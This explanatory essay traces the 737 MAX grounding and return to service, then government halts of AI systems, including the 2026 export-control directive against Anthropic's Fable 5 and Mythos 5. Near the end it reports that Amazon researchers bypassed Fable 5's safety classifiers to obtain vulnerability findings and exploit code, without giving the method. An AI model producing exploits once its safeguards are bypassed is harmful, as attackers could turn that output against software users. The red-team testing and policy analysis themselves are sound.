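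Boeing employees had raised the danger years earlier. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react in four seconds. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test. In June 2016, a Boeing employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack data were wrong. An engineer replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately.

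Most MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed. The FAA had agreed in March 2016, at Boeing's request, to leave it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had meant every MAX to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but discovered in August 2017 that the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which were fewer than one in five. It put off the repair until 2020 and did not tell airlines. Neither Lion Air nor Ethiopian Airlines had bought the display.

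### The Lion Air crash and the November directive

On 28 October 2018 mechanics in Bali fitted the Lion Air aircraft with a refurbished sensor whose readings were off by 21 degrees. MCAS activated on the next flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser motor, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported a problem but did not mention cutting the power, so the next morning's crew had no record of what had saved the aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times as they tried to counter it, and the aircraft crashed about 13 minutes after take-off.

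On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive warning that a single bad sensor could cause repeated nose-down movements and "possible impact with terrain". The directive told pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which included the cutout switches, and listed nine signs that might accompany the fault. It did not mention MCAS. The FAA had removed the name from its draft, and later told Congress it did so because a term that appeared in no pilot's manual might confuse a crew in an emergency.

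Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who studies how people use machines, told the committee that the directive was "clearly insufficient". It did not explain how MCAS worked or require any training, and the signs pilots would see differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser. The FAA was right that pilots needed to act before they diagnosed the fault, but pilots also had to recognise which procedure applied, and the nine signs could all appear while the control column was shaking and several alarms were sounding.

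Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for information. Five days later, Boeing's safety review board classed the fault as a safety issue because it judged that pilots might respond wrongly and lose the aircraft more often than once in a billion flights.

On 27 November, Boeing officials met the Allied Pilots Association, the union for American Airlines pilots. The Boeing officials said a trained pilot was part of the system and would back up the software, and that a fix might take about six weeks. A union official replied that the Lion Air pilots "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane".

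### How the FAA forecast 15 crashes

On 3 December the FAA's staff estimated the danger using the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The method starts with how often a fault is likely to occur over a fleet's future flying. It multiplies this by the chance that the fault causes a crash, and then by the number of people a crash would kill. For the MAX:

- **Expected crashes** = bad sensor readings over the life of the fleet × share of crews who fail to respond properly
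- **Expected deaths** = expected crashes × people on board × 1.05, to allow for people on the ground

The FAA assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and that one crew in 100 would fail. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the agency assumed the other 99 would react within ten seconds. If Boeing never changed MCAS, the FAA expected 15.4 fatal accidents and about 2,900 deaths, even with the November directive in force. The House committee says these would occur over 30 years, but Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) says about 45.

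If one crew in 100 failed, 15.4 crashes would imply about 1,540 bad sensor readings. If one crew in ten failed, the same number of bad readings would lead to about 154 crashes. The forecast therefore depended heavily on the crew failure rate, the figure for which the FAA had the least evidence. 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 Max should be grounded* reports that in 2023 the inspector general found the agency lacked "quantifiable human factors data", such as measurements of how pilots react to abnormal situations.

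By December the FAA knew of two crews who had faced the fault. One had crashed, and the other had survived with help from a third pilot. Two flights are a tiny sample, and neither crew had seen the directive. But the FAA was assuming that 99 in 100 crews would handle the fault after reading the directive's warning, and it had not tested this with pilots.

### Why the FAA let the MAX keep flying

The forecast of 15 crashes assumed no fix, but Boeing was already working on one. The FAA expected it by July 2019, so the risk until then was more relevant. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for the full 30 or 45 years, the forecast implies one crash for every 9,400 to 14,000 years of flying by a single aircraft. With about 400 aircraft in service for seven months, the chance of another fatal crash before the fix was very roughly 1 in 40 to 1 in 60. If one crew in ten failed, the chance would be ten times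 as high.

An FAA review board considered the case at meetings between late November and early February. On its form, the board concluded that "fleet risk is sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until airlines could install the new software. The FAA later told Congress that TARAM was only one tool for such decisions and that it had acted immediately after the crash by issuing the directive and then requiring a redesign. According to the engineering magazine Aerospace America, Stephen Dickson, who became FAA Administrator after the grounding, said the agency had believed the directive was enough.

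Dickson also told a House hearing in December 2019 that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it made the forecast. But in written answers after the hearing, the agency said it knew after the crash that a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down. It also said that when it issued the directive, it had already decided that the permanent solution was to redesign MCAS. The full investigation took another year, but the FAA knew enough in November 2018 to identify the part that needed changing.

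Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, gave House investigators another reason. He said Boeing had designed the cockpit expecting pilots to intervene when something failed, and he regarded them as part of the system. Airliners do depend on pilots in many emergencies, but with MCAS, the failure of one sensor could kill everyone on board unless the pilots responded correctly within seconds, and Boeing had kept the system's existence from them. Bahrami also said he was not familiar with the details of the TARAM forecast. The FAA declined to tell the committee which senior officials had known about it.

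The risk grew while Boeing worked on the software. In the five months between the crashes, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs, bringing the fleet to 387. The six weeks it had mentioned to the pilots' union ended in early January.

In February an FAA office drafted a review of how Boeing had certified MCAS, and found no violation of the rules. The House committee thought this showed that the rules needed to be fixed. The lack of a violation was also a poor reason to keep the aircraft flying, because the FAA's November directive had already described an unsafe condition, which is enough to ground an aircraft. NRC managers had made a similar mistake at Millstone and Davis-Besse by looking for a violation before they would shut down a reactor.

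The FAA was still working out what to teach pilots when the second aircraft crashed. On 30 January Boeing proposed that pilots moving from the older 737 should only have to read about the revised MCAS, claiming that the differences did not affect flight safety. On 1 March the FAA agreed to evaluate the proposal but warned that it might not be enough. Boeing and the FAA planned simulator tests in Miami for 13 March, which turned out to be the day of the grounding.

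The FAA had options short of a grounding. It could have required simulator practice, made Boeing fix the missing alert before delivering more aircraft, or set a date after which the MAX could not fly without new software. The simulator sessions would also have tested the assumption about pilots. Airlines would have objected to the expense, since one of the MAX's selling points was that pilots of the older 737 needed no simulator training. But these measures would have cost far less than stopping the whole fleet.

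### 10–12 March: other countries stop the MAX

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on Sunday 10 March. The aircraft was the same model as the Lion Air plane, which had also crashed soon after take-off.

China grounded its MAXs on Monday. The same day, the FAA told other countries in a notice that the investigation had just begun and that it had no data on which to draw conclusions or act. The FAA did receive preliminary flight data that day, but the data were too sparse to compare with the detailed record of the Lion Air flight, according to the inspector general's 2023 report, as quoted by the aviation news site AVweb.

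Some FAA engineers wanted to ground the MAX immediately, but senior officials overruled them, according to *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023), an Associated Press story in West Hawaii Today. One engineer's draft analysis put the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's standard, according to the Oregon television station KTVZ. The analysis was unfinished, and the officials preferred to wait for better data.

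By Tuesday, regulators in Australia, Singapore, Malaysia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had suspended MAX flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suspended them across the EU that evening. Some airlines, including carriers in Brazil, South Africa and South Korea, had voluntarily stopped flying the plane.

These authorities thought that two similar crashes in five months were reason enough to ground a new aircraft while investigators looked for the cause. They had no better evidence than the FAA about what had happened in Ethiopia. The decision was also easier for countries that had few MAXs and did not build them.

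In the United States, senators from both parties, including Elizabeth Warren, Mitt Romney and Ted Cruz, called for a grounding, as did flight attendants' unions. The pilots' unions at American and Southwest still expressed confidence in the aircraft. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, phoned President Trump on Tuesday and assured him that the MAX was safe.

At 6:10 that evening the FAA's acting Administrator, Daniel Elwell, announced that the agency's review of the MAX "shows no systemic performance issues" and gave it "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". He added that no foreign regulator had supplied data that would justify action. The review covered the MAX's performance across all its flights, nearly all of which had gone well. The FAA could learn little from that record about a rare sensor failure, which it had identified four months earlier as a possible cause of crashes.

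### 13 March: the evidence and the order

Canada closed its airspace to the MAX on Wednesday morning. Its transport minister, Marc Garneau, cited satellite tracking data that suggested the Ethiopian aircraft had climbed and dived much as the Lion Air one had.

The same morning, Boeing asked Bahrami to join an urgent call. By his account, Boeing overlaid the two flight paths on a screen and explained how similar they were. Nobody had yet read the Ethiopian aircraft's flight recorders. Boeing also reported that investigators had found a flap actuator, the device that moves a flap, in the retracted position, which mattered because MCAS worked only with the flaps up. Bahrami said he then walked to Elwell's office and told him, "we need to ground the fleet".

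President Trump announced the grounding to reporters that afternoon, and the FAA published its decision at 3 p.m. In its *Statement On The Temporary Grounding Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2019), the agency attributed the grounding to new evidence from the crash site and "newly refined satellite data." Boeing said it supported the decision.

The FAA grounded the fleet on a suspicion, as it had with the DC-10 in 1979. Its order briefly cited information from the wreckage and satellite data, which together showed "some similarities between the ET302 and JT610 accidents that warrant further investigation" (ET302 and JT610 were the two flights). The FAA said the crashes might have a shared cause, which it needed to understand better and address. The order did not name MCAS or call the aircraft's design unsafe.

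The order barred U.S. airlines from flying the MAX anywhere and everyone else from flying it in the United States. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights, and owners could get permits to fly empty aircraft to storage or repair. Airlines that disobeyed could lose their operating certificates. The order had no end date or restart conditions, and would last until the FAA decided the emergency was over. The FAA lifted it 20 months later, after Boeing had rewritten MCAS and made several other changes.

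US airlines had 74 of the 387 MAXs, so the FAA's order directly stopped less than a fifth of the fleet. In 1979 most other countries followed the FAA in grounding the DC-10. With the MAX, the FAA was almost the last to act, although it had certified the aircraft and had the closest access to its manufacturer.

It is hard to know how much the pressure influenced the timing. Bahrami described the decision as purely technical, and the new evidence did link the crashes more closely. But by Wednesday morning the United States was nearly alone in letting the MAX fly, and that position was becoming harder to defend. The FAA was also relying on Boeing to interpret evidence against its own aircraft. Boeing had told the president the day before that the MAX was safe, yet it also supplied the comparison that led to the grounding.

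### The FAA's defence and its critics

The FAA, which describes itself as "data-driven", argues that early reports of a crash are often wrong and that grounding an aircraft for the wrong reason can disrupt travel without removing the real danger. If regulators stopped a fleet whenever two accidents looked alike, they would sometimes stop safe aircraft. The inspector general's 2023 report gives the agency some support, finding that its steps after the accidents broadly followed its own process for assessing risk, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site.

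The FAA had not updated the order and guidance behind this process for more than a decade, and the inspector general found that the agency's engineers did not all receive or follow the same instructions. The fact that officials followed the process therefore does not show that they made a good decision.

The House committee's majority was much harsher and accused both Boeing and the FAA of gambling with passengers' lives. In an opening statement published by the House Transportation Committee (2019), its chairman, Peter DeFazio, said that the FAA had "rolled the dice" and that its forecast had proved correct. The forecast was probably too optimistic, though. It implied about one crash every two years across a fleet that would grow to thousands of aircraft, but the next crash came within five months, when the fleet had fewer than 400. One crash is not enough to establish the true rate, but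 it is evidence against the assumption that 99 crews in 100 would cope.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review explains how the FAA came to understand MCAS so poorly. Dickson told Congress that the review brought together NASA experts and ten aviation authorities, including those of China, the European Union and Indonesia. It dealt mainly with certification, not the decision to ground the aircraft. It found that the FAA had at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then delegated that review to a unit inside Boeing. It judged that the design would probably have been safer if the FAA had been more involved.

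The review also found that Boeing had submitted information about MCAS in fragments. As a result, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing's certification work could have had trouble passing the important parts to the Seattle office responsible for aircraft already in service. The Seattle office's review board assessed the risk after the Lion Air crash. The Department of Transportation's inspector general likewise concluded in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after that crash.

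The FAA can reasonably defend the three days in March when it waited for evidence that the crashes were connected, and no MAX crashed during the wait. Letting the MAX fly for the previous four months is much harder to defend. The FAA already knew which software had failed and what had triggered it, but it didn't know whether pilots could cope. A few weeks of simulator tests with ordinary airline crews might have answered that question, which the FAA could not safely answer by waiting for more crash data.

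## 2019–2021: how the 737 MAX was returned to service

Boeing had said the software fix might take six weeks, but it took almost two years. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020, 20 months after grounding it. By comparison, the DC-10 was grounded for 37 days in 1979. *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (Levin, 2020) called the MAX grounding the longest of a jetliner in US history. It lasted so long mainly because testing revealed faults that had played no part in the crashes, and because the FAA stopped counting on pilots to react quickly.

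### The simulator test of June 2019

Boeing's first fix made MCAS compare readings from both angle-of-attack sensors, but a single flight computer still processed them. The 737 has two flight computers, and since the 1980s its automatic trim system had used one per flight, alternating between them.

In June 2019 three FAA pilots went to a Boeing simulator to see what would happen if that one computer went wrong. Cosmic rays can flip a bit in a chip, turning a 1 into a 0 or the reverse, which can make sound software give a wrong output. *Newly stringent tests spur major software change for 737 Max* (Gates, 2019) reports that the session covered 33 scenarios in which five bits flipped at once. The testers chose the bits to produce the worst combinations. In one scenario, the first bit told the computer that MCAS was operating when it was not. This disabled the safeguard that stops the stabiliser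 when a pilot pulls back on the control column. A second bit made the stabiliser push the nose down, and the other three added complications.

The pilots recovered with the standard procedure but thought it took too long. They flew the scenario again, deliberately waiting before they responded, and the pilot who was there to represent a typical airline captain lost the aircraft.

Boeing had classed the fault as "major", which allows the crew's response to count as protection. The failed recovery made it "catastrophic", and FAA rules do not allow any single fault to have a catastrophic result. Older 737s had flown 200 million hours with the same computer without this fault, and two former Boeing specialists told Gates that the combination was wildly improbable. But that rule, unlike the FAA's 2018 forecast, does not depend on a guess about how often crews will fail.

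Boeing fixed the problem by having both computers do the calculation and compare results, although it could have used a check inside one computer. If the results disagree, the automatic system does nothing and the pilot flies by hand. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, said the 737 should have worked this way from the start. The change also protected MCAS against many other computer failures, but it meant the FAA had a new software architecture to test. The agency did not finish testing the response to failures until August 2020.

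On the morning of 26 June 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, was still predicting a return by "the end of summer". Boeing disclosed the new fault later that day. Engadget's *FAA discovers another potential risk with the Boeing 737 Max* (2019) reported that the certification test flight would take place on 8 July at the earliest, but it happened almost a year after that date.

### The wider review

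The FAA also re-examined the rest of the system that moves the stabiliser. Some of its wires ran so close together that a short circuit could have moved the stabiliser without any command. The FAA had approved this design even though it broke the agency's own 2007 rule on wire separation, which applied to the MAX but not to earlier 737s. Boeing rerouted the wires in 12 places.

Another concern was the wheel that pilots turn by hand to move the stabiliser once they have cut power to its motor. On the Ethiopian flight, high speed and a badly misplaced stabiliser had made the wheel very hard to turn. The FAA had Boeing measure how much force people could apply to a mock-up of the wheel, and checked the results in flight. A smaller problem emerged in Boeing's own test flights, when a warning light came on because the two computers were receiving slightly different data, so Boeing revised the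 software again.

The FAA (2020) reported in its final summary that more than 40 of its staff worked full-time on the review, which took over 60,000 hours. They spent only about 50 hours on their own flight and simulator tests, but analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's tests. The FAA still relied heavily on the manufacturer's data, though it now made every decision itself on whether the changes met the rules.

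That made Boeing's candour important, but the company damaged its credibility in October 2019 when it handed over instant messages it had found some months earlier. In them, two employees discussed dealings with the FAA during the original certification. The FAA called the substance of the messages "concerning" and said it was disappointed that Boeing had not reported them immediately (FAA, 2021).

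### The FAA's rebuke in December 2019

Boeing kept publishing optimistic dates. After the June test it aimed for October, and in November it hoped for approval by mid-December. Aviation Week's *FAA To Boeing* dates the forecast of approval in the last quarter of 2019 to July, when Boeing used it to support its financial projections. The Air Current reported that the FAA and others saw Boeing's year-end target as overt public pressure. Boeing also warned that it might have to stop building the MAX because it was running out of space to park the planes. The president of the Southwest pilots' union wrote of a concern that this warning was "simply another tactic" to hurry the MAX's return.

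On 11 December Stephen Dickson, the FAA's Administrator, told CNBC (2019) that "Boeing's plan is not the FAA's plan". The next day he summoned Muilenburg to a meeting. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing CEO chastised by FAA chief* (2019) quotes an FAA email telling lawmakers that Boeing's schedule was "not realistic". The email also mentioned a perception that Boeing meant some of its public statements to force the FAA to act faster. Dickson told Muilenburg to focus on the quality and timeliness of the data Boeing was submitting. Boeing replied that it would follow the FAA's timeline and now spoke of a return in 2020.

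The grounding order had set no restart conditions, which left the FAA free to add requirements as it found new faults. It also left airlines with no official date to plan around, so they relied on Boeing's estimates. American Airlines repeatedly removed the MAX from its schedule, at one point until April 2020. Boeing could have stopped giving airlines unreliable dates, even though the FAA could not honestly have given them a better one while it was still finding faults.

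### From the test flights to the final order

FAA and Boeing pilots flew the certification tests from 29 June to 1 July 2020. In August the FAA published a proposed airworthiness directive listing the changes it intended to require, and gave the public 45 days to comment. It received about 230 submissions.

In September regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union met at London's Gatwick Airport to evaluate the new procedures and training. They used airline pilots from several countries, including one pilot with little flying experience. This was much closer to the test the FAA had needed after the Lion Air crash. Dickson, a former airline pilot, took the training and flew the MAX for two hours on 30 September.

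A Technical Advisory Board also reviewed the redesign. Its members came from NASA, the US Air Force, a federal transport research centre and the FAA, and none had worked on the original certification. The board had been meeting since spring 2019 and could say which problems Boeing had to fix before the aircraft flew again. It delivered its final report on 17 November 2020, after the FAA had resolved those problems to the board's satisfaction. The FAA approved the design the same day, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020). On 18 November it issued the final directive and Dickson rescinded the grounding order.

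Airlines could not resume flights immediately. They had to modify each aircraft, and the FAA had to approve each US airline's training programme. The main conditions were:

| Condition | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| MCAS compares both sensors, and shuts off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time | One bad sensor could activate MCAS |
| MCAS acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high | MCAS kept pushing the nose down after pilots corrected it |
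| A limit on how far MCAS can move the stabiliser | Repeated movements added up until pilots could not hold the nose up |
| The two flight computers check each other | The computer fault in the June 2019 simulator test |
| New display software | The alert for disagreeing sensors worked only on aircraft with an optional display |
| Rerouted stabiliser wires | A short circuit could move the stabiliser |
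| Eight new or revised emergency procedures | Crews struggled to recognise the fault among several alarms |
| Ground and simulator training for pilots | Most pilots had not known that MCAS existed |
| A sensor test on every aircraft | The Lion Air aircraft had a wrongly calibrated sensor |
| A readiness flight by every aircraft before any other flight | Mechanical faults might appear only in the air |

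The FAA required the training through its rules for airlines, not through the directive, so it urged other countries to require it separately. On the readiness flight, the aircraft had to reach 20,000 feet and fly with its flaps up, and mechanics then had to fix any fault that appeared.

The two sensors might also disagree by less than 5.5 degrees, or one sensor's readings might swing up and down. To reduce the effect of one erratic sensor, the new software compares the two current readings with its own previous result and uses the middle value. If the three values are 1, 2 and 4 degrees, it uses 2.

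The FAA had also changed what it expected of pilots. After the Lion Air crash, it concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the fault could handle it. It based this on a flight that a third pilot had helped to save. By 2020 it required that safety after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. Under that standard, it could not have let the MAX keep flying in November 2018 on the basis of a warning to pilots.

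The FAA also took back the job of certifying individual MAX aircraft as airworthy, which it had delegated to Boeing. FAA inspectors would examine in person every MAX built since the grounding before issuing its airworthiness certificate. Boeing had about 450 of these aircraft waiting, according to Business Traveler USA's *FAA Lifts Ban on 737 Max* (2020).

### Objections to the fixes

The final directive, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), answers the public comments one by one. Relatives of people killed on the Ethiopian flight wanted the FAA to remove MCAS. They and other critics argued that Boeing should change the shape of the aircraft instead of using software to correct the effect of its larger engines. Some wanted the FAA to ground the MAX permanently or certify it as a new type. The FAA replied that it judges whether a design meets the rules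 and does not choose the design. Its test flights had shown that the MAX was stable with or without MCAS. The aircraft needed MCAS only to make the control column heavy enough at high angles of attack.

About 30 comments concerned the number of sensors. If two sensors disagree, a computer cannot identify the faulty one, but with three it can ignore the one that disagrees with the others. The FAA answered that MCAS does not need to identify the faulty sensor, because it can switch off and the aircraft is safe without it. This is a good answer about MCAS, but a faulty sensor can also cause a false stall warning and unreliable speed and altitude readings, which switching off MCAS does not stop.

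Pilots' unions asked for a way to silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. The FAA refused because some pilots could not easily reach the breakers from their seats, and a pilot who pulled the wrong one might create another hazard. It had also tested crews with the false warning running and found that they could still control the aircraft.

The families and the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, a union that also represents FAA engineers, objected to the whole warning system. When the FAA first certified the MAX, it exempted the aircraft from parts of a newer rule on cockpit alerts, including a requirement to minimise the effects of false ones. The FAA replied that the system was much like the one on the previous 737, which had proved reliable. This is its least convincing answer, because false alarms had added to the crews' workload in both crashes. Its defence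 was partly sound, because the new software removed the repeated nose-down movements, which the FAA considered the largest part of that workload.

The families also asked for the safety analysis behind the decision. The FAA said that the law barred it from releasing Boeing's proprietary data, and that manufacturers might share less if it did. The agency had published a summary of nearly 100 pages, which was enough for some commenters to make detailed engineering arguments. But the original certification had given outsiders reason to want to check the calculations, and they could not do that from the summary.

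The public comments changed very little. The FAA corrected and simplified two checklists, updated references to Boeing's instructions and lowered its estimate of the time needed to test the sensors. It had already flown the new design before it asked for comments, and was unlikely to reconsider it.

### Europe and China

Regulators abroad had received the same data from Boeing, but each country decided for itself when the MAX could return. EASA approved the aircraft after the FAA and made further demands, whereas in 1979 the Europeans had let the DC-10 fly before the Americans did. EASA allowed crews to pull the stick shaker's circuit breaker to silence it, as the pilots' unions had asked, and restricted some landing approaches flown on autopilot. It also got Boeing to commit to developing a third source of angle-of-attack data, calculated from other instruments. Canada, too, let crews silence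 the stick shaker.

China took much longer than the United States or Europe to approve its return.

EASA and the FAA agreed that the redesigned MCAS was safe enough to fly. They differed mainly over how much help a crew should get with the other effects of a failed sensor. Congress later sided with the critics and passed a law requiring the MAX fleet to have both the extra angle-of-attack system and a way to silence false warnings. The deadlines depend on when the FAA approves a larger version, the 737-10.

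### What the grounding cost Boeing

Most of the cost of the halt came from the months the aircraft spent on the ground. The FAA estimated that the modifications and sensor test would cost at most $11,610 per aircraft, or about $836,000 for the 72 American aircraft covered by the directive. That estimate excludes pilot training, the readiness flights and Boeing's development costs. Southwest's chief executive said the grounding had reduced his airline's operating income by $830 million in 2019 alone, about a thousand times the FAA's estimate.

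Boeing kept building the MAX for most of 2019 and was still making 42 a month in December. This protected its suppliers and the jobs of the 10,000 people at its Renton factory. But airlines pay much of an aircraft's price on delivery, so Boeing was spending money on aircraft it could not deliver. It eventually halted production for several months. Compensation to airlines and the disruption to production cost Boeing billions of dollars. By comparison, the two civil penalties that the FAA proposed against Boeing in early 2020 came to about $25 million, and neither was for MCAS.

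The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, because two of its pilots had misled the FAA officials who decided what MAX training should cover. Boeing avoided a trial by agreeing to pay a fine and compensation and to improve its compliance programme. A jury acquitted Mark Forkner, the only employee prosecutors charged. In 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge rejected the terms. Prosecutors then offered to drop the charge in return for further payments and safety spending. The judge dismissed the case despite objections from victims' families, so Boeing was never convicted.

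Congress also changed how the FAA certifies aircraft by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot, and the FAA has more say over which company employees do certification work on its behalf. These provisions address Boeing's failure to explain MCAS properly, but the FAA still delegates much of the certification work to manufacturers.

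### The door plug and the production cap

In April 2021, after the grounding ended, Boeing recommended that airlines temporarily stop flying some MAX aircraft because of a manufacturing fault that could affect a backup power control unit.

A more serious manufacturing fault appeared in January 2024, when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight. The cabin rapidly lost pressure, but nobody died. The next day, the FAA grounded 737-9s with the same kind of plug, although it had not grounded the MAX after the Lion Air crash. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) barred each of these aircraft from flying until its operator had inspected it and corrected any faults.

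The decision was easier than in 2018 because the grounding affected only one version of the MAX and an inspection could show whether a door plug was secure. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold the plug in place on the Alaska Airlines aircraft were missing. The problem was in how Boeing had built the aircraft, so no redesign was needed, and airlines were flying the 737-9 again within weeks.

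Inspecting the existing aircraft could not show that Boeing would build the next ones properly, so the FAA also refused to let the company increase MAX production until the agency was satisfied with its quality control. The cap let airlines keep using the aircraft they had. It mostly hurt Boeing, though airlines waiting for new aircraft also suffered. It also gave Boeing a reason to improve its factories after the grounding ended. The FAA has since raised the limit.

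## 2023–2026: AI systems that governments have halted

In the United States and Europe, a company can release an AI model without anything like a type certificate or a reactor licence. Governments that wanted to halt an AI system have therefore mostly used laws written for other purposes. Italy stopped ChatGPT under data protection law in 2023. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls against two models made by Anthropic, which then switched them off for everyone. California's suspension of Cruise's driverless cars most resembled an aircraft grounding, because those cars needed a state permit.

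### ChatGPT in Italy and Cruise in California

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. Ten days earlier, a software bug had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had shown no legal basis for training its models on personal data and did not check whether users were children. The order took effect immediately, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy.

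In April the Garante said ChatGPT could return once OpenAI explained how it used personal data, let people object to the use of their data for training, and asked users their age. ChatGPT was back on 28 April, about four weeks after the order, and the Garante left stricter age checks for later. As with some of the reactor shutdowns of May 1979, the halt was short because the company knew what it had to change and could do it quickly.

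Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, lost its permits partly because of a crash and partly because of what it told officials afterwards. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. The department considered the cars unsafe and said Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

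According to the DMV, Cruise showed officials a video that ended before the dragging, which they learned about from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play all of it but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. Because the DMV depended on Cruise for information about its cars, a software repair alone could not resolve the case.

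The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to satisfy the DMV to get its permits back. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days after the suspension. It still had not regained the California permits when General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024.

### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and block the answers. Anthropic left a margin for error by setting the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well.

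At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The directive took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available. The letter did not give details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

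The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* infers that the Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the department privately "inform" a company that it needs an export licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent these "is informed" letters to American chip companies about particular customers with links to China, but it had never used one to cut off all foreigners from a product that previously needed no licence.

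Under export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export, which is how the directive reached Anthropic's staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time).

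If Just Security is right about the law, officials had to link a model that finds software flaws to weapons of mass destruction. They may have had a good argument, but outsiders could not examine it. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX on a suspicion, it at least published an order with a brief explanation and a deadline for challenging it in court.

### The Amazon report and Anthropic's reply

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models in its cloud. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took concerns to the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

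Anthropic called the finding narrow. On 12 June it said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass, and that the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known. It argued that this did not justify recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". No company can yet make a model immune to every bypass, so applying the same standard would stop nearly every new frontier model.

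Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to lose. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing that month and that a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion. But a group of cybersecurity leaders supported its main point in a letter urging Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to reverse the order. They argued that models of this class were good at finding and exploiting software flaws but not uniquely good.

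Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter and explained it to Hendrix (2026) in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*. Mythos stands out because it can search an enormous amount of code for hours and then build complete attacks from the flaws it finds. As Stamos understood the report, Amazon did not claim to have got Fable to do that. He said that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 would do what Amazon had asked without any bypass, because they had no such filter. Security teams had also started to find Fable useful for defence, and they lost access to it under the order.

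### The officials' reasons and the critics of both sides

The officials never published their case, but one can reconstruct a fair version of it from Anthropic's own statements. Fable is Mythos with safeguards, and Anthropic had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release. Amazon's researchers found a gap in those safeguards within days of the launch. Anthropic also expected someone to eventually find a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. An official who took this seriously might want Fable halted while experts worked out how large the gap was.

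That argument could support a pause long enough to repeat Anthropic's comparison with other models, but it is a much weaker reason to keep Fable off once the comparison was done. It also cannot explain why the directive covered only foreigners, since an American criminal could have used the same bypass. The most likely explanation is that export law, which applies to foreigners, was the fastest power available.

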